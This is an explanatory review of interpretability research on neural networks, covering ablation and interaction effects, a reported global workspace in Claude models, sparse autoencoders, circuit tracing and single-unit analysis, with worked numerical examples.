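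Their separation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative results counted as zero. For example, if removing block A lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, and removing block B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A perfect double dissociation would approach 1.

The results depended on the function each unit applies to its total input. Softplus is a smooth version of the function that replaces negative totals with zero, and tanh squeezes every total to between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found clear groups of specialised units in softplus networks but not in tanh networks.

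| Way of dividing the network | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The value of zero comes from sorting the units by how much their activity varied in each task. A trained search for a better ordering only raised it to 0.08. So the tanh networks had separable computations, but nobody could find them by assigning whole units to tasks.

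### How far the subspace result goes

A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues checked for this in ten other networks, trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus depending on a cue. Reordering and rotation revealed almost no separation in these networks. Trained linear maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. This is good evidence that the separation revealed by the trained maps was present in the networks.

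The size of the effect is less certain. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the best result across all the block sizes and stretching limits the team tried. During training, they also kept the version of the map that did best on a rough substitute for the final score. Both choices favour higher scores, although the final test used new trials.

The choice of tasks matters even more, because the team picked two that share no computation. When they tried pairs that do share some, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, the best score in tanh networks was 0.002. It's reassuring that the method doesn't find separation everywhere, but this also means the clean result applies to a case where nothing forced the tasks to overlap. Many of the tasks a language model performs probably have to overlap. Answering a question in French and translating it into English, for example,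 both require understanding French.

The researchers also specified both functions in advance and trained the map with examples of each. So the method can confirm that two known functions are separate, but it can't list a network's modules. Saha and colleagues leave open whether it would work with more than two functions.

They also tested pretrained image and language models. For images, they trained a map to separate content and style into two blocks, using photographs repainted in many artistic styles. In one model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its nearest neighbours in the content block were. Reordering alone produced almost no difference between the blocks. They found a similar split between grammar and meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

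These tests show that the information is arranged in separate directions, but not that the models use it separately, because nobody removed a block to see what the model could no longer do. A direction can predict information well and still have little effect on performance when removed. In the team's own networks that judged motion and colour, the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence accounted for 77% of its variation, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues suggest testing next whether removing the content block harms object recognition and spares judgements of texture.

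### A criterion for splitting a network

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal criterion for when a network can be split into parts that together preserve its behaviour. It applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Each part is a smaller network for one category, made by switching off some of the original's units. Each part scores its own category, and the category with the highest score is the output.

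Most inputs are easy to classify, so a bad split might still give the right answer for nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore concentrate on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the network's answer. In practice, they use the 20% of inputs with the smallest gap between the two highest scores. A split passes if it meets three conditions:

- The recombined parts disagree with the original network on no more than 10% of these inputs, after allowing for sampling error.
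- No two parts overlap by more than 50%. The overlap is the number of units they share divided by the number that either of them uses.
- Each part leaves out at least 30% of the original's units.

The conditions on size and overlap rule out trivial solutions. One standard method for shrinking networks changed only 1% of the answers near the boundaries, but the parts it produced overlapped by up to 99%, so they were essentially copies of the same network.

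Lee and colleagues tried their method on four combinations of network and task. The three networks were BERT-small, which is a small language model, and two image classifiers.

| Network | Task | Disagreement near boundaries | Met the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | Sorting texts into 14 categories | 5% | Yes |
| BERT-small | Sorting news into 4 categories | 21% | No |
| ResNet-34 | Sorting pictures into 10 categories | Over 10% | No |
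| DeiT-small | Sorting pictures into 10 categories | Over 10% | No |

Their conclusion that language models can be split in this way and image models cannot is too strong, since the same language model failed on one of its two tasks. A good split may also still exist where their method failed to find one. The method assigns whole units to parts, so it would miss any modules that run across units, like those in the tanh networks.

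The one success is also limited, because the parts were only about as distinct as random halves of the network. Each part kept half of the units, and the largest overlap between any two parts was 36%. Two random halves would share about a quarter of all the units and together contain three quarters, which is an overlap of 33%. Random halves would probably not have preserved the network's answers, though.

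The part for one category worked poorly alone, disagreeing with the original network on 51% of the inputs near that category's boundary. The recombined network still gave the same answer as the original about 95% of the time near the boundaries, because the final answer depended on how that part's score compared with the other 13 parts' scores.

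## Why explaining each module does not explain the network

Two parts of a network interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other, as with the competing scores in Lee and colleagues' text classifier. If the interactions are strong, someone who knows exactly what each part does may still be unable to predict what the parts will do together.

### The smallest interaction

Suppose a network has two parts, a and b. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the network's output is a × b.

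| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Whether a is +1 or −1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Someone who sees only a therefore can't predict the output better than chance. The same is true of someone who sees only b, but someone who sees both will always be right.

Experiments on one part at a time can also miss this. Switching a from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2 when b is +1 and lowers it by 2 when b is −1, so the average effect is zero. If the output were a + b, the switch would always raise it by 2, and studying each part alone would be enough.

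If −1 stands for 0 and +1 stands for 1, a × b is −1 whenever exactly one input is 1. Networks 1 and 2 detect this same condition, so the example is less artificial than it looks.

Testing parts in pairs isn't always enough either. If the output is a × b × c, any two of the three parts still predict it only at chance. The number of groups that might need testing grows very quickly:

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
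|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | About 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | About 10^301 |

Most of these possible interactions may be too weak to matter, especially if the network is near-decomposable. But researchers still have to find the ones that do matter, and they can't tell which those are from an account of each part alone.

### The search for a Donkey Kong transistor

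Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run real video games, and it recorded the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal.

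Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games could still draw its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. About 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 were necessary for only one. If these results had come from a brain, someone might have wrongly concluded that the cells necessary for only one game were dedicated to that game.

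Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specialised for a game. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two binary digits, and disabling it stops any game that needs that job while starting up. Another game might need the supposed Donkey Kong transistors just as much. Whether a transistor matters depends on which instructions the rest of the chip is carrying out, so the experiment measured an interaction that looked like a property of the transistor alone.

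Other standard methods also found real patterns that explained little:

| Method | Apparent result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | The chip has several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples have no direct role in setting the brightness |
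| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) does not affect the registers (which also store numbers) | It does affect them |
| Summarising all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing memory | This is correct, but it doesn't explain how the chip processes information |

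They also measured how often 64 of the transistors switched on together. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was very wrong about how many would switch on at the same moment. This can happen with a product a × b, where neither a nor b is correlated with the output but any two of the three values determine the third. It can also happen when many weak correlations add up to a strong one, so we can't tell from this measurement alone which kind of interaction the chip has.

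A good explanation of the chip instead covers both its modules and the cycle that connects them. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals might make the arithmetic unit add the numbers in two registers and store the result, after which the chip reads the next instruction. Engineers also know how each module's output depends on its inputs, and how to build the modules from transistors. A system can therefore be understood even when thousands of transistors interact strongly.

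### Would better methods have worked?

Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists' current approaches can't explain the chip, not that neuroscientists could never understand it. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, for example, disabling transistors would have been more informative. Researchers who already knew that processors contain adders could also have searched for one.

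In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests working upwards from single transistors. Researchers would set the voltages on one transistor and measure its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the basic logic gates. Next they would test larger circuits, such as an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the pieces together. This would probably work on the chip, but it requires researchers to choose sensible groups to test at each stage. Benster acknowledges that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether the brain has a neat hierarchy.

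Another reply is that the methods examined the wrong level. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) compares behaviour to software and asks whether examining the processors is the best way to discover the processes they carry out. Someone who has worked out what a game must calculate has a much better idea of what to look for in the chip.

The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain or a language model. Engineers kept the chip's levels separate so that programmers could write games without thinking about transistors, so there is little reason to expect one transistor's activity to have much to do with a game. Learning adjusts connections directly according to how well the whole system performs, without separating the levels in this way. The essay suggests this is why researchers can find features in language models and neurons that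 respond to particular people.

This is a good reason not to assume that methods which fail on a chip will fail on a trained network. But the chip is also easy to explain because its levels are kept separate, so a programmer can use an adder without knowing how it works inside. Training doesn't require modules to exchange information in such an orderly way. A trained network's parts could therefore be easier to label than transistors even though their interactions are harder to describe.

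### When a second injury undoes the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took the approach Lindsay recommends and tested ablation on an artificial network. The network had only 19 neurons and played Space Invaders. An algorithm loosely based on evolution had designed its connections. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, so it had learned something but was a weak player.

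In tests that removed one neuron or connection at a time, cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost no harm.

Neuron 0 turned out to control the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting only the inhibitory loop let the neuron become so active that the player froze. Cutting the exciting input as well solved the problem:

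| Inhibitory loop | Exciting input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Cut | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Cut | Plays normally |
| Cut | Cut | Plays normally |

Neuroscientists have seen similar effects in cats and people, where a second brain injury can restore an ability that the first one took away. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that double dissociations have the same problem, because they also rely on removing one part at a time.

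To account for combinations, they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. The method adds the parts in every possible order, records how much each part changes the score when it joins, and averages those changes. In this example, the player scores 1 for playing normally and 0 for freezing. Both connections are cut at the start, and the score is 1.

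- If the loop joins first, the score stays at 1. The input then joins and changes nothing.
- If the input joins first, the score falls to 0. The loop then joins and raises it back to 1.

The loop's average contribution is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the input's is (0 − 1) / 2 = −0.5. The input's negative Shapley value shows that it can do harm, although cutting only the input would have suggested that it didn't matter. In the full network, the loop also had a high positive value and the input a clearly negative one.

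Even 19 neurons can be combined in over half a million ways, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Sampling makes it feasible to analyse larger networks, but a Shapley value is still an average, and it doesn't show how a part does its job. Fakhar and Hilgetag worked that out by examining the connections they had identified with the method and observing the effects of cutting them. This was practical because only a few interactions were strong.

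### Compensation in language models

Removing part of a language model can also have a deceptively small effect, because later parts sometimes compensate. Suppose a model needs to give the right word a score of 10. Part A adds 8, and a later part, B, adds whatever is missing. If A is removed, B adds 10 instead of 2, and the score stays the same even though A normally supplies most of it.

| Test | A adds | B adds | Score |
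|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model intact | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Remove A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove A and hold B at its usual value | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Removing A doesn't change the score, although A normally supplies most of it. Removing A while holding B at its usual value lowers the score, which reveals A's contribution. The first test shows whether the model can work without A, and the second shows what A adds in normal operation. But holding B fixed puts the model into a state that it would never reach naturally.

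Compensation can occur even when no part acts as a backup. Transformers usually rescale the running sum to a standard size before using it, so removing one contribution increases the effect of the others. Suppose the sum is (6, 4), where the first number measures support for the right word, and A supplied half of the 6. Removing A leaves (3, 4). After rescaling both sums to length 1, the first number falls from 0.83 to 0.60, a drop of 28% rather than the 50% expected from A's share.

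A researcher who ablates parts one at a time could therefore conclude that a model hardly uses a part that is responsible for most of its output. Removing A and B together would reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher knew to try that pair.

### How a large model shares information

Interactions are easier to study if the parts of a network exchange information in a common format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that some large language models have one. They worked at Anthropic, mostly with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked for activity that a model could put into words. They found it with a method called the Jacobian lens:

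1. While the model reads a text, record the running sum at one layer and one token.
2. Work out how a tiny change to each number in that sum would affect each number in the final sum, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these sensitivities is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the tables over many tokens in 1,000 texts.
4. To read a layer, multiply its running sum by the average table, then use the model's own last step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

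The highest-scoring tokens are the words this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Each token also has its own direction in the layer's activity, so the researchers can add or remove a concept as well as detect it.

Averaging helps separate a general tendency to output a word from the way the model uses it in one text. But it can hide interactions. In the a × b example, a tiny increase in a changes the output by b times as much, and that change averages to zero. The lens would therefore miss a direction that worked like a, however important it was.

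Gurnee and colleagues call the activity that the lens picks out the J-space, and compare it to a workspace that many processes share. It holds about 25 active directions at a time and accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity. Its contents become meaningful a little over a third of the way through the model, and in the last few layers they mostly reflect the next word.

In between, the workspace often contains steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider".

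To test whether the model uses these contents, the team replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, a swap produced the answer matching the new concept in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

One concept can also serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps worked across 16 kinds of question about countries, animals, months and numbers. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts, especially numbers, that were only weakly present in the workspace before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in directions that the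 lens doesn't match.

The team also tested whether activity outside the workspace could change the answer. They built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the workspace. The inside part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the representation's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team held the relevant workspace contents at their original values. The outside part had therefore worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the workspace.

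The model's weights are consistent with a shared format. In the middle layers, blocks of ordinary units amplified workspace directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Attention heads are parallel components that carry information between tokens, and the team found a small group of them that was especially good at passing on workspace contents. In one test, the researchers inserted a concept while the model was reading and asked the model to identify it. Switching off these heads reduced its success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

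### What survives without the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest workspace directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. They tested what the model could still do.

| Little affected | Badly affected |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Answering questions with a hidden step |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Summarising and translating |
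| Finding an answer in a passage | Completing analogies and writing sonnets |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering trivia questions without options |

With the widest removal, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, and Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on the badly affected tasks. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could read intermediate results from what it had written. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the workspace, but the trivia results suggest that this is true only of some kinds of recall.

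A model may use information that is in the workspace for a task without taking it from there. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then said that the passages were in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the language. But when the team asked it to continue the passages, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

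A similar test used text with lines of roughly equal length. The model could break its own lines in the right place without any number appearing in the workspace. When the team asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not affect where the model broke its lines.

So the model can use the language or line length without going through the workspace. Knowing that "Spanish" is in the workspace isn't enough to predict what changing it will do, because the effect depends on the task.

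### How far it resembles the brain's workspace

The name comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes work separately and a global workspace makes selected information available to all of them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, find the resemblance striking but have several reservations. Anthropic had invited outside commentaries, and the team ran further tests in response to commentators' questions.

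Information seems to enter the brain's workspace all at once or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache thought the original experiments had not shown this in the model. The team then gave the model inputs that mixed two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture, but from around the start of the workspace it settled on one country or the other. This answers part of the objection, though Dehaene and Naccache still don't know whether the model's limits resemble the brain's.

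They also thought 25 concepts was a lot, since people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. The number may be inflated because the lens counts words, and several words can describe one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer.

Two structural differences are harder to dismiss. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the model's workspace is a set of directions in units that also carry everything else. The brain's workspace also keeps information active by looping signals. In a transformer, signals pass through the layers only once per token, although later layers can continue the work of earlier ones and the model can use its earlier output as input.

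### The processing around the workspace

A common format could make a large model much easier to explain. If each pair of 100 parts exchanged information in its own format, researchers would have to learn 4,950 formats. If all the parts used the workspace, researchers would need to learn only one format and how each part reads and writes it. But over 90% of the variation in the model's activity lies outside the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues have no evidence that the processing there divides into clear modules. In the theory about the brain, specialised processes surround the workspace, but nobody has identified such processes in the model.

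The team also doesn't know what causes information to enter the workspace, and can't reliably predict which tasks will need it. The lens lists words without showing how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear whether the model was working out how many legs a spider has or reading about eight spiders with injured legs.

Replacing "France" with "China" in the workspace makes the model answer "Beijing", so something in the model must look up the capital of whichever country is there. But even a successful swap like this doesn't show which units look up the capital or how they do it. Researchers try to fill such gaps with circuit tracing, which maps how features affect one another.

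## What current methods recover from large networks

Circuit tracing maps how features affect one another, so researchers first need a list of features. They usually get one from a sparse autoencoder or a closely related model. Other methods start from single units or pieces of the weights. Each method can only find interactions between the kinds of part it starts with.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activity of one layer of the model they are studying. Its encoder turns the layer's activity, x, into a longer list of feature activations, f. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

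- f = r(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)
- rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_pre

Each W is a table of weights, each b is a list of constants, and r replaces negative numbers with zero. Every feature has one column in W_dec, which is its direction in the layer's activity. Training minimises

squared difference between x and rebuilt x + λ × sum of f

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards having few active features. The number λ sets the balance between them. (Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the strongest few activations.)

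The three arrows from the superposition example, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), show why training needs both terms. If only A is present, the activity is (1, 0), which the decoder can rebuild from one A. But the three arrows add up to zero, so two As plus one B and one C also make (1, 0). Both answers rebuild the activity exactly, but the second wrongly reports B and C. The penalty is λ for the first answer and 4λ for the second, so training favours the correct one.

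The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate A's strength. If the true strength is 1 and the autoencoder assigns A a strength of f, the error is (1 − f)² and the penalty is λf. Their sum is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with a λ of 0.2, the autoencoder assigns A a strength of 0.9 and rebuilds a slightly weakened copy.

In large models the losses are much bigger. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on one layer of OpenAI's older model GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced that layer's real activity, the model predicted text only about as well as it would have with 10% of its training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that studying circuits requires inserting autoencoders at several layers, which may make the predictions worse still.

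A larger autoencoder rebuilds more of the activity, but its features also tend to split into narrower ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found this in *Circuit Tracing* with a closely related kind of network. They wrote twelve prompts that the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific with larger dictionaries (lists of features).

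The penalty on using many features at once probably favours more specific features in larger dictionaries. Suppose a text about a war needs the word "during". A small dictionary might use one feature for "during" and another for war, while a larger one has room for a single "during a war" feature in place of the two. Specific features can also take over cases from general ones, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. The number of features depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, so it isn't a count of the network's parts.

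Features can also look meaningful when a network has learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without allowing for chance, and so found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence unless researchers have also tried the method on a random network, much as the digital sphinx needed a control with random wiring.

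The volume of output is also a practical problem. An autoencoder reads one token at a time, and Anthropic reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording. Its researchers have tried averaging the running sum over a whole turn of the conversation before applying the autoencoder. This shortens the list but discards the order in which features appeared.

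Even a perfect list of features would leave out how the features interact. If a model multiplied a by b, an autoencoder might find features for a, b and the answer, but the list wouldn't show that the model got the answer by multiplying a by b.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, designed circuit tracing to supply those connections. It works like this:

1. Train a transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from that same activity, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a block of ordinary units and predicts what comes out. In the version the team used, a feature can contribute to the output of its own block and of every later block.
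2. Put the transcoder in place of all these blocks. The result is called a replacement model.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. The team adds error terms that make up the difference from the original model, and fixes attention at the pattern it had in the original.
4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The strength of a link is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the weight between the two nodes.
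5. Prune the graph. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Change some features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

Before the corrections in step 3, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. After the corrections the two match exactly, but only because the error terms force them to. The corrected model is like a straight line that touches a curve at one point and can be badly wrong further along, which is why the team needs step 6.

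Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A shortcut also leads from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

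The team then tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

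### Two paths for one sum

An addition problem, 36 + 59, shows more clearly how parts work together. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku solves it along parallel paths. One path computes the last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Others estimate that the answer is about 92, and combining these results gives 95.

Suppressing the features for either number's last digit shut down the last-digit path and left the rough estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for rough size did the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation on this prompt, which makes the two paths one of the clearer examples of functional modules in a commercial language model.

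The graph predicted exact answers less well. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

The graph also contains a step that might look unnecessary: a feature that is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A bit of algebra shows why the model can't go straight from the digits to their sum. A unit adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Write T(x, y) for the total it receives from the digits x and y. Since each digit contributes a fixed amount,

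T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

If the unit has to be active whenever the digits add up to 5, both totals on the left must be positive, so at least one on the right must be too. But the pairs on the right are 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which add up to 4 and 6, so the unit will also respond to at least one wrong sum. The model avoids this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

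### Why a graph is not a map

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the team groups similar features by hand to make a readable diagram.

For some prompts, most of the nodes are error terms. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write malicious software, disguising the request with scrambled capitalisation and spelling. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

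Each graph also covers only one prompt. To get something more like a connectome, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. But millions of features read from and write to the same running sum, so almost all of them have some connection, including pairs that are never active together. As a result, a feature for saying the name of a game had many strong connections to unrelated features.

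To address this, the team multiplied each connection by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. Many more of the remaining connections then made sense. But this hides inhibition. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, and their connection scores zero however strong it is. Single-prompt graphs can also hide inhibition because they leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer, which the researchers found only by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. Modules that work by switching each other off would be easy to miss with either approach.

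The graphs also predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. This is a serious weakness if the goal is to combine local explanations into an explanation of the whole network.

### Adding attention

Fixing the attention pattern in step 3 makes the links simple to calculate, but the graph then can't show why the model attended to one earlier word rather than another. Sometimes that is all that needs explaining. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally", and the original graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. When the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct answer.

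Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying what it finds at the current token by what it finds at the earlier one. Once researchers have split both into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum of (feature i here) × (feature j there) × (weight for the pair i, j)

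Suppose the current token has a "looking for a name" feature at strength 2, the earlier token has an "is a name" feature at strength 3, and the weight for the pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is missing, the pair adds nothing. This is the a × b interaction again, and it is built into every attention head. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of tokens.

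A few kinds of pair often dominate. In the Aunt Sally text, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what those heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead. The team had to do this in 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct.

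The new method also has limits. More attention to one token leaves less for the others, so a full explanation has to cover both why one token received attention and why the others received less. The team has to look for those effects by hand. To follow individual attention heads, they switched from transcoders to autoencoders at every layer. This means that links passing through blocks of ordinary units are no longer simple sums and may apply only to the prompt being studied. Other groups have since built versions of circuit tracing for open models, but Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability tools, lists only small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters.

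### Single units reconsidered

These methods all exist because researchers once saw little hope of interpreting single units. Anthropic (2023) described a unit in an image network that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When researchers rated the units of a small language model that year, the median unit scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not guess what it did. Work in 2026 has changed this view considerably.

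Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits made of units in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". The team ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activity. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

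faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference with all units − preference with no units)

"No units" means that every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with no units and 4.8 with the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. The team also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their averages, to check that the preference disappeared.

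About 200 units were enough to score almost perfectly on both tests, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. Units had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the combined output of a block instead of the units inside it. Circuits made from the units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the combined output. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the rest of the gap between units and autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues also found the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in small groups of Llama's units, without training a replacement model.

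In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Many jobs that seemed unrelated made sense once Cammarata knew how the unit had developed. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

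Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. Counting poles also makes units look cleaner. In the example with arrows A, B and C, a positive value on unit 2 means B and a negative one means C. A positive value on unit 1 means A, and a negative one could mean B or C. If the features appear one at a time, three of the four poles have a single job, even though the layer stores three features in two units. A high share of clean poles alone therefore doesn't rule out superposition. Cammarata's evidence also includes retrained image networks, in which ordinary design improvements made nearly all the last-layer units easy to interpret.

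In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what units add to the running sum as well as what activates them. One unit in Llama adds the name John in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but those units generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

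Units can also be used to detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected units did this better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples.

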